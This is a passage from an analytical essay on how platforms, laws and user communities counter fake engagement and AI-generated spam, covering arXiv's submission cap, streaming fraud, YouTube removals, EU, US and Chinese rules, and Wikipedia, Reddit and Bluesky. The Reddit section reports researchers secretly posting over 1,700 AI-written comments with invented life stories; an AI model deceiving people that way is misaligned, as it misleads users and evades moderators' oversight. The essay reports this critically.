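Community Notes gives better evidence about creators, since a correction appears under the post for everyone and cuts its spread. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note, and compared them with accounts whose posts had attracted proposed notes that X never displayed. The first correction changed the number of posts by −0.1%, with a margin of error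 of under three percentage points either way, and the number of misleading posts did not change significantly.

The quarter of accounts that had been most misleading beforehand posted 10.2% more after a correction. Their misleading posts rose by about 8%, though that increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons. The clearest rise, of 11.9%, was in misleading posts that were neither political nor very toxic. These users may have moved to subjects that note writers watch less closely, or they may just have posted more of what they usually posted, but the data don't show which.

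A note penalises one post but doesn't affect the author's later posts, apart from a dip in reposts and replies during the first week. An author who publishes a lot can tolerate that. A ranking that used bridging approval for every post would give authors a stronger incentive to earn that approval, because the reach of each post would depend on it.

The closest thing to a contest for bridging approval is among note writers, who have competed for it on a live platform since 2022. AI systems that could produce notes in bulk joined them in 2025. Of the notes that reached a verdict, raters found 88.8% of the AI ones helpful, compared with 68.5% of the human ones. Raters praised the AI notes' sources and neutral tone, and complained most often that the notes were unnecessary. The signal has therefore faced some competition without an obvious collapse in quality. However, note writers have much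 less to gain than creators, because a successful note doesn't bring the audience, advertising income or votes that a successful post can. Few people will spend $30 to fake a note unless it starts to bring such rewards.

A company could run the missing test by changing the ranking for everyone in one country or language and keeping the old ranking in a similar one. Most of the audience for creators there would see the new ranking. Researchers could compare what the same accounts posted before and after the change, and ask a random sample of users whether the posts ranked highest a year later were still worth seeing.

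## Limits, payment rules and taxes

A platform can discourage gaming without changing its ranking formula. It can limit how much each person posts, stop paying for junk, or remove the accounts that produce it. Economists have also proposed charging people or companies for the attention they take.

### arXiv's cap on papers

Researchers post papers on arXiv, the world's largest preprint server, before peer review. Volunteer moderators check each submission, so time spent on one paper is taken from others. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a small proportion of authors were using a disproportionate amount of this time with low-quality papers. As a result, other authors' papers could wait days or weeks.

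arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Before AI, Boboris explains, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few people who were well above it.

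arXiv tightened its rules several times before it turned to a cap. In late 2025 it stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one, and in May arXiv announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop. Since 1 October, each submitter has been limited to two papers per calendar month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

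In the first month of the cap, submissions rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A limit on each person does not limit the total, because it affects only the people above it. These invented figures show how little it may remove:

| Papers each submitter would send | Submitters | Papers without a cap | Papers with a cap of two |
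|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 800 | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| **Total** | **33,800** | **40,000** | **37,600** |

The cap removes 6% of the papers. If the number of submitters then grows by 10%, the total rises to 41,360, which is more than before the cap. If all 33,800 submitters used their full allowance, they would send 67,600 papers.

The cap also applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. Five colleagues who take turns can submit ten papers a month, much as an operator on X can avoid the penalty for frequent posting by using several accounts. The endorsement rule should at least make it harder to recruit new submitters for this purpose.

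The cap may have held some papers back despite the October record. Submissions often rise in October. In 2024 they rose roughly 17%, from 20,569 in September to about 24,000, while this year they rose 4%. The cap was also meant to save moderators' time, so a fall in support tickets or waiting times would be better evidence of success than the submission total. The September submissions generated almost 9,000 tickets.

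Avasthi (2026) objects to the cap because someone with AI tools and an automated laboratory may now get results in days instead of months, and the cap blocks a third paper whether it is good or worthless. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. In Avasthi's view, the amount of science that enters the record now depends on how much time volunteers have. A limit that rose with an author's record of accepted papers would answer part of this objection, but it would favour established authors over newcomers. X already limits AI note writers in a similar way.

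### A shared pool of royalties

Music streaming services generally put part of their revenue into a pool and divide it according to each track's share of all streams, rather than paying a fixed price per play. The pool is a commons in the strict sense, because almost anyone can upload music and a euro paid to one artist is not available to another.

Suppose a service has €1,000,000 to divide among 1,000 million streams, so each stream earns €0.001. Somebody then adds 50 million fake streams. The same €1,000,000 is now divided among 1,050 million streams, and the payment per stream falls to about €0.00095. Honest artists together lose €47,619 to whoever arranged the fake streams, and receive the remaining €952,381. An artist with a million real streams loses only about €48 and would probably not notice.

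Artists can also be tempted to buy streams for themselves. If the same artist bought a million fake streams for €300 and nobody else did, the artist's income would rise from €1,000 to €1,998, for a profit of €698. If every artist doubled their streams this way, each would earn €1,000 again and would have wasted €300.

US prosecutors alleged in an indictment unsealed in September 2024 that a musician had used 1,040 automated accounts to play his songs about 661,000 times a day. They said that he spread the plays over thousands of AI-generated tracks so that none would look suspicious, and that he collected more than $10 million in royalties over several years.

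In 2024, Spotify began requiring a track to reach 1,000 streams in 12 months before it earns recording royalties, and began charging labels and distributors for tracks with flagrant artificial streaming. The minimum makes it pointless to upload huge numbers of songs that each get a few plays. If the 50 million fake streams in the example were spread over 100,000 tracks, each would have 500 streams and earn nothing. But the operator could play half as many tracks twice as often and be paid in full. The minimum also affects honest musicians with small audiences, although at €0.001 a stream, 900 real plays would have earned only 90 cents.

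Spotify also deleted 75 million tracks in 2025, including mass uploads and duplicates, according to 凤凰网's *先生成后治理 美媒：AI垃圾内容泛滥成灾 科技巨头也坐不住了* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a New York Times report. That figure is a better measure of supply than of harm, because a track that nobody plays takes nothing from the royalty pool, although it may clutter search results. Deezer, a French streaming service, reported in spring 2026 that nearly half of the tracks it received each day were AI-generated, and that many of them had never been heard by a user.

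Deezer has labelled AI-generated music since June 2025. It leaves these tracks out of its algorithmic recommendations and pays no royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent. In January 2026 it said that up to 85% of the streams of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent. If these tracks received 2% of all streams, fraudulent streams of them would make up at most 1.7% of the total, worth up to €17,000 of the €1,000,000 in the example. Deezer's approach protects the pool without banning AI music, but fake streams that it fails to detect still earn royalties.

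Streaming services can make fake streams less profitable, even when nobody detects them, by dividing each subscriber's payment only among the artists that subscriber plays. Suppose a subscription costs €10 a month, of which €7 goes to artists. If the service pools this money and pays €0.001 per play, a bot account that plays 20,000 tracks in a month takes €20 from the pool. If the service instead divides each subscriber's €7 separately, the same account can earn at most €7, less than the subscription cost. SoundCloud introduced this kind of payment for some artists in 2021. It does not stop people from hijacking real subscribers' accounts, and it changes how much honest artists earn, depending on how much else their listeners play.

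Payment rules have an advantage over ranking rules because services pay royalties weeks or months after the streams. A fake like may affect a post's ranking within the first hour, but a service that discovers a fake stream three weeks later can still refuse to pay for it.

### Advertising money for mass-produced videos

Video platforms have helped create the problem by paying for views. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* notes that TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays largely according to virality, and as of August 2026 required at least 100,000 views in the previous 30 days. A maker of AI videos told Michigan Public (2025) that he had earned $9,000 from YouTube advertising in his best month, more than a year's pay in the kind of entry-level job he expected to get after graduating. Each video took him an hour or two to make.

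In July 2026, YouTube clarified which videos cannot earn advertising money. TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則* (2026) lists low-quality repetitive videos, emotionally manipulative videos, and videos in which AI characters discuss sensitive subjects. Channels that upload large numbers of these lose their advertising income. The rule targets bulk production, so people can still make an occasional video with AI.

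Some evidence suggests that changes in payment affect what people post. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026), a study of coordinated Chinese-language accounts on Japanese-language X, found that their activity coincided with changes in X's payment policy and looked commercial. The timing is weak evidence that the policy changes caused the activity. X had suspended 710,595 of the 734,173 accounts by the time the researchers checked, but this does not show how much the accounts had posted or earned by then.

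Cutting off payments does nothing to stop creators who earn their money elsewhere. A channel that sells a dubious investment course, or promotes a political party, can do without advertising income as long as the platform still recommends its videos.

### Removing channels and reporting posts

YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said combating AI slop would be a top priority for 2026, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026). By the end of January, 16 of the 100 most popular slop channels that Kapwing had listed in November were gone or had lost all their videos. The Express Tribune's *YouTube cracks down, deletes 4.7b views of AI spam videos* reports that those 16 channels had more than 35 million subscribers combined.

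*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026) reports removals on a much larger scale. A system developed by the Google researchers removed 130,000 channels from a "major" video platform in six months. Operators can use AI to make every video slightly different, so a search for copies misses them. The system therefore looks for groups of related accounts and checks whether they post synthetic material that follows a pattern. A language model helps it recognise new kinds of spam. The 130,000 channels belonged to 50,000 groups, an average of fewer than three channels per group.

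The paper does not name the platform, and Outlook Respawn reports in *Google AI spam system terminated 130K channels in six months* that Google has not confirmed it was YouTube. In a response quoted by 凤凰网, YouTube said that academic research does not reflect all the layers of protection it uses. The number of removals is hard to interpret without knowing how many new channels the same operators opened over those six months.

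Google's research site lists another abstract under the same title, by Liu, Tan and Liu (2026), which gives test results instead of the 130,000 removals. The test covered 16,250 suspicious channels a week, and the system wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05% of innocent ones. Even if nearly all the suspicious channels had been innocent, that would be at most about eight mistakes a week. The abstract does not explain who decided which channels were innocent. If the system and human reviewers both mistook a legitimate business with several channels for a spam network, the test would not have counted it as an error.

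Google has a second system, SAFE, in which one AI agent coordinates three specialist agents that examine a group of channels. SAFE is meant to imitate a human investigator and gives a verdict on the whole group. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google's SAFE uses 4 AI agents to investigate YouTube slop networks* that Google's three-page paper on the system contains no test results.

Plenty of spam still gets through. In August 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* that channels with invented stories about the collapse of Democratic-run states were drawing huge numbers of views. A month later, YouTube acted against a group of "ghost creators", but only after journalists had named their accounts (Tani and Massara, 2026, *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’*).

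In August, LinkedIn added a "seems like AI slop" option to the menu on each post, and more than a million people used it in two weeks. According to TechRadar's *Over a million people have clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button*, LinkedIn says these reports and changes to its detection systems cut views of content classified as slop by 40%. The figure covers only the slop that LinkedIn recognises. If creators learned to avoid its classifier, views of classified slop would fall even if users saw as much slop as before.

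People can also fake reports. For example, a consultant could ask friends to report a competitor's posts. LinkedIn says it combines many signals and has safeguards against using reports to target other members unfairly. It also privately notifies authors whose posts attract enough reports, which gives people who write clumsily with AI a chance to improve before they lose their audience.

### Missed spam and wrongful removal

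Some creators say that the clean-up has hurt them by mistake. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) describes people who make videos without showing their faces. They say that their work is entirely human-made, but that YouTube's algorithm now favours presenters on camera. These are complaints rather than measurements, and a channel can lose viewers for many reasons. On Substack, a newsletter platform, writers have complained that a new AI detector misjudged posts they had written themselves.

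A platform that wants to remove more spam usually has to accept more mistakes of this kind. Suppose that a platform has a million channels, of which 50,000 are spam, and can set its detector to be strict or cautious:

| | Strict | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spam caught | 90% | 70% |
| Share of honest channels wrongly flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| Spam channels missed | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Honest channels removed | 9,500 | 950 |
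| Honest channels as a share of removals | 17% | 2.6% |

About one in six of the channels the strict setting removes is honest, despite its apparent accuracy, because there are 19 times as many honest channels as spam ones. It leaves up 10,000 fewer spam channels than the cautious setting but removes 8,550 more honest ones. The cautious setting is therefore better if removing an honest channel does at least 1.2 times as much harm as leaving a spam channel up. That is likely if the honest channel is somebody's livelihood, but less so if each spam channel reaches millions of people.

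Even a small error rate affects many people on a large platform. Content ID, YouTube's automatic copyright filter, made 757.9 million claims in the first half of 2022, according to *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026). If only one claim in a thousand was wrong, the filter would have made about 758,000 mistakes in six months. Such filters also cannot properly account for copyright exceptions that allow some uses without permission.

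Judging whole groups of channels together catches operators who would otherwise move to their next account, but a single mistake can shut down an honest company's entire output. Platforms can limit the damage by using milder penalties when they are less certain. A creator who wrongly loses a month of advertising income can be repaid after an appeal, but viewers who leave during a ban may not come back. Platforms also have too little reason to look for their own mistakes, since creators bear most of the loss.

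Penalties deter an operator only if they arrive soon enough. If a spam channel costs $150 to set up and earns $100 a month, the operator loses $50 when the platform removes it after one month but makes $50 when removal takes two. A platform that takes two months to remove spam channels will therefore keep attracting new ones, even if it eventually catches them all.

### Deposits that senders can lose

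A price can discourage junk messages without anyone having to identify them, but a flat fee also discourages good ones. In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (2006), Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed a refundable deposit for email. A stranger puts down a deposit to send a message, and the recipient sets the amount. After reading the message, the recipient either returns the deposit or keeps it. People on the recipient's contact list pay nothing.

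The deposit works because senders usually have a good idea of how welcome their messages will be. Suppose the deposit is 5 cents. If 2% of recipients object to a useful newsletter, its sender loses an average of 0.1 cents per message. If 98% object to spam, the spammer loses an average of 4.9 cents per message. A spammer who makes one $20 sale for every 100,000 messages earns only 0.02 cents from each, so the spam no longer pays. A flat fee of 5 cents would also stop the spam, but it would cost the newsletter's sender 50 times as much as the deposit does.

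Loder and his co-authors showed that recipients can sometimes do better with deposits than with a free filter that never makes a mistake, because a deposit can compensate them for reading an unwelcome message, while a filter can only block it. But recipients may keep the money even when they liked the message. If everyone did, the deposit would become an ordinary fee. Recipients have more reason to be fair to senders they want to hear from again than to strangers.

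Email providers tried a simpler version in the early 2000s. Under the Bonded Sender programme, companies that sent bulk email posted a bond and lost part of it if complaints rose above a set rate. Similarly, LinkedIn users spend paid credits to message strangers and get the credits back if the recipient replies.

No major platform appears to have tried deposits for recommended posts. The design would have to change for a feed, because a post may reach a million people, and few of them would bother to decide about a fraction of a cent. The platform could instead ask a random sample of viewers whether the post had misled them, and withhold part of the deposit in proportion to the objections. Random selection would prevent a rival from organising the complaints. The withheld money would have to go to a third party, so that neither the viewers nor the platform would gain by finding fault.

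A deposit that a large company would hardly notice might keep a student from posting at all. A small refundable deposit for each new account would be easier to afford. At $5 an account, an honest user would have $5 tied up, while an operator who lost 1,000 accounts would forfeit $5,000. In 2025, verifying 1,000 accounts with British phone numbers cost about $100.

### A tax on attention capture

Belgroun and colleagues propose taxing platforms for the attention they take. They treat attention as a product that platforms supply and advertisers buy. The users whose attention is sold are not a party to the sale, so the price leaves out harm to their health, their control over their time, and politics. A tax that makes companies pay for such harm is called Pigouvian, after the economist Arthur Pigou. It should equal:

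**tax = social cost of one more hour − platform's own cost of one more hour**

Both costs are measured at the amount of attention that would be best for society. In a simple example, advertisers will pay 10 − *Q* cents for an additional hour when platforms already sell *Q* billion hours. Capturing that hour costs the platforms *Q* cents and does 2 cents of harm to other people. Without a tax, the platforms sell 5 billion hours at 5 cents each. The best amount is 4 billion hours, where the 6 cents advertisers will pay for another hour equals the platforms' 4-cent cost plus the 2 cents of harm.

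A tax of 2 cents an hour brings the market to that point. The platforms pay the tax, but they pass half of it on to advertisers, who pay 6 cents instead of 5. The platforms keep 4 cents instead of 5. In a real market, the split would depend on how easily each side could do without the other. Platforms that share advertising income with creators might also pay them less, which would make slop less profitable but also reduce honest creators' income.

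Nobody knows the true harm of an hour, so Belgroun and colleagues discuss substitutes. One, from a 2022 proposal by Carnovale and Ramirez, charges a platform for each user who spends more than a set time on it:

**tax = Σ f(user's time − threshold), for users above the threshold**

With a threshold of two hours a day and a rate of 0.1 cents a minute, a platform would pay nothing for someone who stayed for one hour and 12 cents for someone who stayed for four. Carnovale and Ramirez would base the rate on the revenue from extra time, because revenue is easier to measure than harm. They expect platforms to respond by, for example, stopping notifications to people near the threshold. Belgroun and colleagues suggest adding a similar charge for notifications above a set number.

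Time spent on a platform is a poor measure of harm because it doesn't reflect what people get from watching. Belgroun and colleagues acknowledge that a good course on YouTube may be worth more than the same time spent on short entertaining videos. Under the tax, a platform full of clickbait would pay nothing if people left after 90 minutes. The tax could even discourage platforms from dealing with gaming. YouTube's demotion of trashy videos eventually raised watch time, so the company might have paid more tax for improving its recommendations.

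Governments would also have to decide which companies to tax. They could tax only platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union, which already have extra legal duties there. Smaller platforms could then use the same techniques untaxed, and a large company might split its service into several apps to stay under the threshold. In Anderson and Peitz's model, small platforms have the least reason to limit advertising, so exempting them could shift attention to platforms that waste more of it.

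Supporters can point to other taxes that rely on rough measures. Many countries tax carbon emissions although economists disagree about the damage each tonne does. At some French airports, airlines pay a noise tax that funds protection against noise. Belgroun and colleagues knew of no country that had taxed platforms for capturing attention. Uganda introduced a social media tax in 2018, but users paid it, and it was meant more to silence critics than to protect attention.

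## Law and self-government by users

A tax on attention would raise platforms' costs but leave them free to run their feeds as they like. Governments can also forbid particular practices, and the European Union, the United States and China all have rules that cover fake engagement. Users can make rules too, as the farmers and herders in Ostrom's studies did. Wikipedia's editors, Reddit's volunteer moderators and people who build feeds on Bluesky already do.

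### Europe: duties for the largest platforms

The EU's main law on platforms is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). Its heaviest duties fall on "very large" platforms, which the law professor Steve Peers (2026) describes as those that 10% of the EU's population (about 45 million people) visits each month. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which platforms qualify and enforces these duties itself.

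Each of these platforms must assess the systemic risks from its design and use at least once a year. The law lists four groups of risks: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and security; and harm to health, children and well-being, including gender-based violence. The platform must examine how its recommendation system affects these risks and consider deliberate manipulation, including "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service". It must then take reasonable and effective steps to reduce the risks, and it must pay for an independent audit each year.

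Gaming therefore matters under these articles only when it contributes to one of the listed harms. Ten thousand fake followers clearly could do so for an election candidate but probably would not for a cake shop, although they distort the ranking just as much in both cases.

Other articles require all but the smallest platforms to explain in plain language which criteria matter most in their rankings and why. Very large platforms must also offer a version of their recommendation system that does not rely on profiling, such as a chronological feed. This protects users from bad predictions, but a creator can still flood a chronological feed by posting constantly.

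The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For TikTok's owner, ByteDance, that could be about $11 billion, going by the $186 billion in sales that it reportedly hoped for in 2025, a figure given by Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. These are the main recent steps against X, Meta and TikTok:

| Company | Subject | Step |
|---|---|---|
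| X | Blue ticks, advertising records, researchers' access to data | €120 million fine, December 2025; X is challenging it in court |
| X | The Grok chatbot | Investigation still open in December 2026 |
| Meta | Reporting illegal posts and appealing against moderation | Binding commitments, November 2026 |
| Meta | Addictive design | Preliminary finding of a breach, July 2026 |
| Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding of a breach, December 2026 |
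| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding of a breach, February 2026 |
| TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary finding of a breach, November 2026 |

The fine against X was the first under the EU's Digital Services Act. Twitter's blue tick used to mean that the company had checked who owned an account, but X sold it to anyone without checking who they were. ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reports that regulators called this deceptive. A misleading tick damages trust in much the same way as a fake like. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the law, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The court case continues, and in September the US government applied to join it on X's side.

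The latest finding against Meta is the one closest to gaming. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission says that millions of scam advertisements were shown billions of times in the EU, and that Meta failed to detect fake accounts set up to post them in bulk. The Commission suggests that Meta verify its advertisers. Meta can still contest the finding.

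The Commission objected to how TikTok's feed uses engagement. If someone repeatedly watches videos about weight loss, the system treats this as interest and recommends more, as Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) explains. TikTok disputes the finding. In December 2024, after Romania annulled the first round of its presidential election, the Commission opened a separate investigation into whether TikTok did enough to stop coordinated manipulation of its recommendations. Neither of the TikTok findings in the table concerns that question.

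The system depends heavily on what companies choose to assess. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its platform. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Users then had Grok generate at least 23,000 such images. A platform that prefers not to know how many of its likes are fake could similarly leave them out of its assessments, unless auditors or outside researchers check.

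### The United States: a ban on the trade

The American rule applies to people who buy and sell fake engagement rather than to platforms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, adopted it in August 2024, and it took effect that October. It bans fake reviews, paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative, and buying or selling "fake indicators of social media influence". These include followers, likes and views from bots, hijacked accounts or accounts that don't belong to a real person.

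Sellers break the rule if they knew or should have known that the indicators were fake and buyers could use them to misrepresent their influence for a commercial purpose. Buyers break it if they use them that way. In 2025 the maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation. If courts imposed that for a single purchase, someone who expected to gain $100 from fake likes would lose money on average once the chance of a fine exceeded about 1 in 530.

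The FTC had already settled in 2019 with Devumi, a company that had filled more than 58,000 orders for fake Twitter followers. The settlement included a $2.5 million judgment, which the FTC agreed to suspend once Devumi's owner had paid $250,000. A year later, Nevado-Catalán and colleagues could still track 58 English-language panels. The Supreme Court made it harder for the FTC to recover money in 2021, and the new rule partly makes up for this by letting the agency seek penalties for a first offence.

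In December 2025, fourteen months after the rule took effect, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible breaches. The letters carry no fines, so they do little to raise the 1-in-530 chance. The rule also has large gaps. It does not cover someone who buys likes purely to help a political cause, and it does not make platforms responsible for merely hosting other people's fake reviews. Some sellers are also abroad, such as the apparently Russian one that the NATO centre paid.

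### China: control of the ranking itself

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. The rules, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies, prohibit services from using algorithms to register fake accounts, produce false likes, comments or reposts, or manipulate trending lists to influence public opinion. Services must explain the basic principles of their recommendations and let users turn off personalisation. Services that can sway public opinion must also register their algorithms with the authorities within ten working days of launch.

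Unless another law sets a different penalty, regulators can warn a service and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or if the breach is serious, they can stop it from publishing new material and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). A suspension would hurt a large platform far more than a fine this small.

From November 2024 to February 2025, the agencies ran a campaign that targeted, among other things, manipulated trending lists. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration disciplined three social media companies, Weibo, Kuaishou and Xiaohongshu, for too much celebrity gossip in their trending lists. Officials can evidently get platforms to respond quickly. But gossip may be popular without anyone faking its popularity, so removing it does not make a list harder to game.

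### Ostrom's design principles

Elinor Ostrom looked for features that long-lasting commons shared and failed ones tended to lack. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the eight principles she arrived at. In plain terms:

1. Everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people may take is in proportion to what they contribute.
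3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them.
4. The people who monitor the resource are users or answer to users.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities accept the users' right to organise.
8. In a large system, smaller groups govern themselves within larger ones.

The third principle distinguishes self-government from good customer service. In *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions*, Frey, Keegan and Krafft (2019) argue that designers of online communities have usually assumed an administrator who can impose any rule. Suggestion boxes and non-binding polls may make such a system seem more legitimate, but the administrator still decides. Frey and colleagues recommend a "constitutional layer", meaning rules about who can change the other rules and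 how.

| | English Wikipedia | A Reddit community | A custom feed on Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the boundary? | Editors, who reserve some pages for experienced accounts | Moderators, within Reddit's rules | Whoever builds the feed |
| Who monitors? | Volunteer editors and their bots | Moderators, automatic filters and Reddit's staff | The builder, while Bluesky moderates the network |
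| How do penalties rise? | Warning, temporary block, indefinite block | Removal of a post, temporary ban, permanent ban | Often in one step: exclusion from the feed |
| Who settles disputes? | Other editors, then an elected committee | The same moderators, in most cases | Nobody, but users can switch feeds |

### Wikipedia

Anyone can edit most of Wikipedia, but on some contested subjects an account must be at least 30 days old and have made 500 edits, so preparing a fake account to edit them takes time rather than money. Editors watch pages they care about, and anyone can inspect every change and reverse it.

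In 2015, Wikipedia volunteers uncovered a network of 381 accounts that had been charging businesses to create or protect articles about them. Administrators blocked the accounts and deleted 210 articles. This is good evidence that editors can find organised gaming, but it doesn't show how much they miss.

AI has made it easier to write a plausible Wikipedia article. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) estimated that more than 5% of new English articles in August 2024 contained a lot of AI-generated text. Many of the flagged articles were self-promotional or one-sided. A year later, the editors who had to clean up these articles adopted a rule that lets administrators skip the usual week of discussion and delete pages that show clear signs of unreviewed AI writing.

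Wikipedia also offers less to anyone who games it. It has no feed that ranks articles by likes, it pays nothing for views, and since 2007 it has told search engines not to count its outgoing links when ranking pages. Its relative success may be due as much to these low rewards as to its institutions.

### Reddit

Reddit is a better test because its communities rank posts by votes. In *Influencing Recommendation Algorithms to Reduce the Spread of Unreliable News*, J. Nathan Matias (2023) reported an experiment with the moderators of a large news community. They randomly chose some discussions of articles from unreliable sources and posted messages encouraging readers to check the facts. Across 1,104 discussions, the messages led to more fact-checking and lower vote scores. Over time, the plain fact-checking message moved articles down by as much as 25 places on average, enough to drop them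 off the front page.

This is unusually direct evidence that users can protect a ranking without any change to the algorithm. But readers could check that the articles were bad, and moderators did much worse against deception that readers could not see. Over several months ending in March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating community and invented life stories for some of the accounts. Reddit's filters caught some of these accounts, but the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them.

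Reddit communities also fall short on Ostrom's third and sixth principles. Members usually don't elect their moderators, and banned users generally have to appeal to the people who banned them. Unhappy members can start a rival community, but they have to persuade the others to move.

### Bluesky

On Bluesky, anyone can build a feed and others can choose to use it. When a user opens one, Bluesky requests a ranked list of posts from the builder's server and places no constraints on the list. *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) describes a feed that shows posts about research papers. The feed had about 1,000 daily users in 2025, when Bluesky had more than a million.

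The feed includes a post if it links to a site that hosts papers or contains at least three relevant keywords. Both tests are public and easy to meet. But the feed draws only on accounts that the user follows, and it shows the newest posts first. A spammer who links to a paper would therefore still reach only their own followers, and fake likes would not raise the post's position.

The remaining weakness is that an author could gain by posting often or when many people are online, because users were four times as likely to like a post at the top of the feed as one that never rose above fifth place. Greenwood and Garg did not test whether anyone tried this. In their usage records, accounts with abnormal access patterns were responsible for about 30% of all sessions, so activity data can easily mislead.

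This protection comes from one builder's choices, and other feeds may lack it. A feed that ranked posts by likes would count every fake like on the network, and none of the engagement that the NATO centre bought on Bluesky in 2025 disappeared during its test. Users have no vote on a feed's rules. Frey and colleagues note that people can sometimes discipline the owners of online communities by leaving, if leaving is easy. Bluesky users can switch feeds with a swipe and keep their followers, so leaving a feed is a more realistic threat than quitting a whole social network.

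### Why the principles strain at scale

Escalating penalties work only if offenders keep the same identity. Suppose a platform warns an account for its first offence, suspends it for the second and bans it for the third. An operator who can verify American accounts for 26 cents each can commit three offences with each account, at a cost of less than 9 cents per offence. Punishing first offences more harshly would raise that cost, but it would also punish newcomers who did not know the rules.

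Ostrom's farmers often shared a canal with the same neighbours for decades, so a cheat had to face the people who had lost water. A feed has no settled membership, and most users will never meet again. Most also have little reason to spend time on its rules. In 2012, Facebook let users vote on policy changes that included ending such votes. About 669,000 people took part, and 88% of them voted against the changes. Facebook adopted them anyway, since the vote would have been binding only if 30% of users, roughly 300 million people, had taken part.

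Smaller groups within a platform avoid some of this trouble, but they stay independent only as long as the owner allows it. In June 2023, more than 8,000 Reddit communities closed to protest new charges for third-party apps. Reddit told moderators that it could replace them if they kept their communities closed, and it removed some. In 2024 it began requiring moderators to get its approval before making a public community private.

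Wikipedia is owned by the non-profit Wikimedia Foundation, but its editors have more bargaining power than Reddit's moderators. When the foundation banned an English Wikipedia administrator for a year in 2019, many editors protested and some administrators resigned. The foundation then let the site's elected committee review the ban, and the committee lifted it. Wikipedia's text is free to copy, so its editors could take it elsewhere if relations broke down completely, whereas Reddit's moderators can't take their communities with them.

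### Proof that an account belongs to a person

A platform could restore a boundary by requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) discusses how to do this without learning anyone's name.

An issuer, such as a government office, first checks that an applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential. It then helps the applicant store a secret key on a phone. When a platform asks for proof, the phone shows mathematically that it holds a valid key without revealing which one. It also sends a code calculated from the key and the platform's name. The same person always produces the same code on that platform, so a banned user cannot simply rejoin. Another platform would receive a different code, so the two cannot match their records.

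This would make a million likes much harder to fake, because the operator would need a million people. It would help less where a few signals are enough. An attack on Community Notes that needs fewer than ten ratings would need fewer than ten willing recruits. People could also rent out their credentials, and misleading headlines would still work.

The harm identity checks do to privacy depends on their design. Starting in 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identities of people who posted. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular services. The Constitutional Court struck down the law the next year, finding that it restricted speech without clearly reducing illegal posts. China has required platforms to check users' identities since 2017, and its regulators still run campaigns against paid posters.

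A credential that hides names avoids the worst of these dangers, but someone still has to decide who gets one. People without documents could lose access, and dissidents may not trust a government issuer. A wrongful ban would also do more harm if the victim could not open another account, so a platform that adopted personhood checks would need a better appeals system. The platform could limit these harms by letting anyone post but counting only verified people's likes in the ranking. People who declined to verify could still post anonymously, but their preferences would not affect the ranking.

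### Objections to state action

American officials have criticised the Digital Services Act as censorship. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU enforces its law objectively and has the evidence to defend the fine against X in court. In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the US Department of Justice objects mostly on jurisdiction, arguing that the Commission reached beyond X to Elon Musk personally and to his unrelated companies. The Act's heaviest duties also apply to some Chinese and European companies, according to Peers.

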